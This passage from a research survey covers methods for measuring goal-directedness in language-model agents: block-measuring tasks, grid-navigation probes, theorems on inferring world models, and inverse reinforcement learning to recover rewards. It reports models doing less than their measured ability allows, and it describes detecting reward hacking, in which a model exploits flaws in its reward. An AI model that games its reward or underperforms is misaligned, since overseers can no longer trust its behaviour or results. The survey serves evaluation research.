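Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The longer context of the larger tasks did not explain this difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each only once. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no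 better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Encouragement would not help an agent already doing all it could, so inability does not explain the whole shortfall. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measured abilities would allow.

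The method's weakest point is that it also estimates ability from behaviour. A model that took one measurement in the subtask and one in the full task would score about 1, even if it could have taken ten. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, so a model is more likely to show its full ability on short ones. They also assume that models know how the parts of a task fit together. The models' written reasoning usually supported this, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

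A low score may also reflect another goal. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would act like a penalty on each extra measurement. The model could then be balancing two goals as well as it can, while the score measures only its success at the one in the prompt. The study excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so its results may not carry over to the reasoning models that developers now use as agents.

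### Looking inside a model as it navigates

If a model heads for the wrong square, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a different goal or has misjudged where the goal square is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combine behavioural tests with measurements of the model's internal activity. They study GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small open model from OpenAI, as it moves through a grid towards a goal square. They show the model the whole grid at every step, which keeps limits on perception and memory from confusing the results. When models could see only part of the grid, even leading ones often retraced their steps unnecessarily.

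The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. The model chose fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in those with more walls, as we would expect if its ability limited its performance. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

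Further tests included a key. In some grids the model had to collect it to open a door, but in others the key had no use.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key with no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

When there was no door, 75% of the language model's wrong moves took it towards the key. An observer using a Boltzmann model would explain this by giving the key a small reward of its own. But the runs also fit another explanation, that the language model learned from other games that keys usually matter and mistakenly believes this one does, without wanting keys for their own sake. The results with two paths are weaker evidence. The difference in success is about four percentage points, which could be chance, and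 the 67.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the language model takes that path when there is no key.

Arghal and colleagues looked for the model's beliefs using probes, which are small models trained to predict a fact, such as the agent's position, from a larger model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned, its activity carried less information about the layout and later moves, and more about the next move.

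A map of this kind can help explain a failure. If the map puts the goal in the wrong place and the model goes there, a mistaken belief is a better explanation than the lack of a goal. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The prompt already contains the goal's location, so finding it inside the model doesn't prove that the model is trying to get there. The results also come from one small model in one type of environment, so they may not apply to other agents.

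### What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) take an agent's policy and goals as given and infer what the agent must have learned about its environment, whereas IRL methods infer the agent's goals.

Their goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. A bounded agent has a maximum failure rate $\delta$ and a maximum goal depth $n$. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

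$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices between two incompatible sub-goals. Suppose a door opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. The agent can succeed either by having the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes or by having it open more than $k$ times, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" as $k$ rises past the number of openings it should expect. The observer can infer the probability that the door opens from this switching point, without looking inside the agent.

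For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ gives an error of at most 0.075. If the agent fails more often, with $\delta = 0.9$, the bound rises to 0.22, but it falls to 0.071 if the agent can also handle goals with 1,001 sub-goals. The agent's model can miss rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not have learned the probabilities at all.

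The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment in which the agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. A language-model agent whose harness deletes old messages may not see the full state. The failure rate also doesn't distinguish inability from reluctance. An agent that chose to avoid one of the two sub-goals would fail more often, and the bound on the error would be looser.

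Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask whether an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new situation. They assume that the observer can see the utility the agent receives, and that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its original environment. The observer doesn't know the rest of the agent's model.

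In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, the first treatment works half the time and the second always works. The system then has to treat patients who all take another drug that gives them good blood pressure. The observer has no evidence of what the system expects the treatments to do for the other 60% of patients once the drug has given them good blood pressure.

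The second treatment's advantage among the 40% with good blood pressure adds $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ to its advantage in average success rate. The other 60% of patients could add or subtract up to 0.6. The system may therefore believe that the second treatment is better by up to 0.8 or worse by up to 0.4, and the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose. If 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the second treatment would be better by 0.35 to 0.55, and the observer could rule out the first treatment.

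A surprising choice in a new situation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has a hidden goal. The medical system has the same goal throughout, and the observer knows that goal. Bellot and colleagues add that an observer also can't infer from an agent's behaviour alone whether it believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

The two results are compatible because the observers have different evidence. Richens and colleagues' observer sees how the agent responds to many goals in an environment where nothing relevant is hidden. In the medical example, the observer sees how the agent responds to only one goal, and hidden differences between patients affect the outcome.

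### Recovering the rewards behind a language model

Most work on IRL for language models builds a reward function from human data and then uses it in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this work. Some researchers have instead tried to recover the reward from an already trained model.

*IR³* (2026) does this to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. It compares a model trained on human feedback, $\pi_E$, with the baseline model from before that training, $\pi_0$. Its behaviour model is a Boltzmann policy relative to the baseline. For a prompt $x$ and a response $\tau$,

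$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the baseline gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training makes them equally likely, the inferred reward for the second is higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. The method avoids this by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which all the others come from the baseline.

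This is the commuter's formula with $\lambda = 1$ and the baseline model in place of the overall action frequencies, so the observer doesn't mistake the baseline's tendencies for rewards. The formula also gives the best unrestricted policy when training penalises departures from the baseline, with rewards measured in units of that penalty. Real training may not reach that policy, or the network may be unable to represent it. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy, but a limit on the model can also exclude the true reward.

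Suppose two kinds of question are equally common, but the text that distinguishes them has dropped out of the model's context. The reward favours response A by 2 for the first kind and response B by 2 for the second. These differences cancel on average, so the model does best by keeping its baseline probabilities. The observer, who can see the whole prompt, wrongly infers that the model's training rewarded both responses equally.

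*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. It assumes the examples come from a soft-optimal source, so that the log-probability of each token equals its reward plus a shaping term. The shaping terms cancel over a whole text, and the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can serve as a reward for further training. Neither behaviour model has a term for limited context or computation. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests testing learned rewards under different assumptions about how people think, which could show how much a result depends on the behaviour model.
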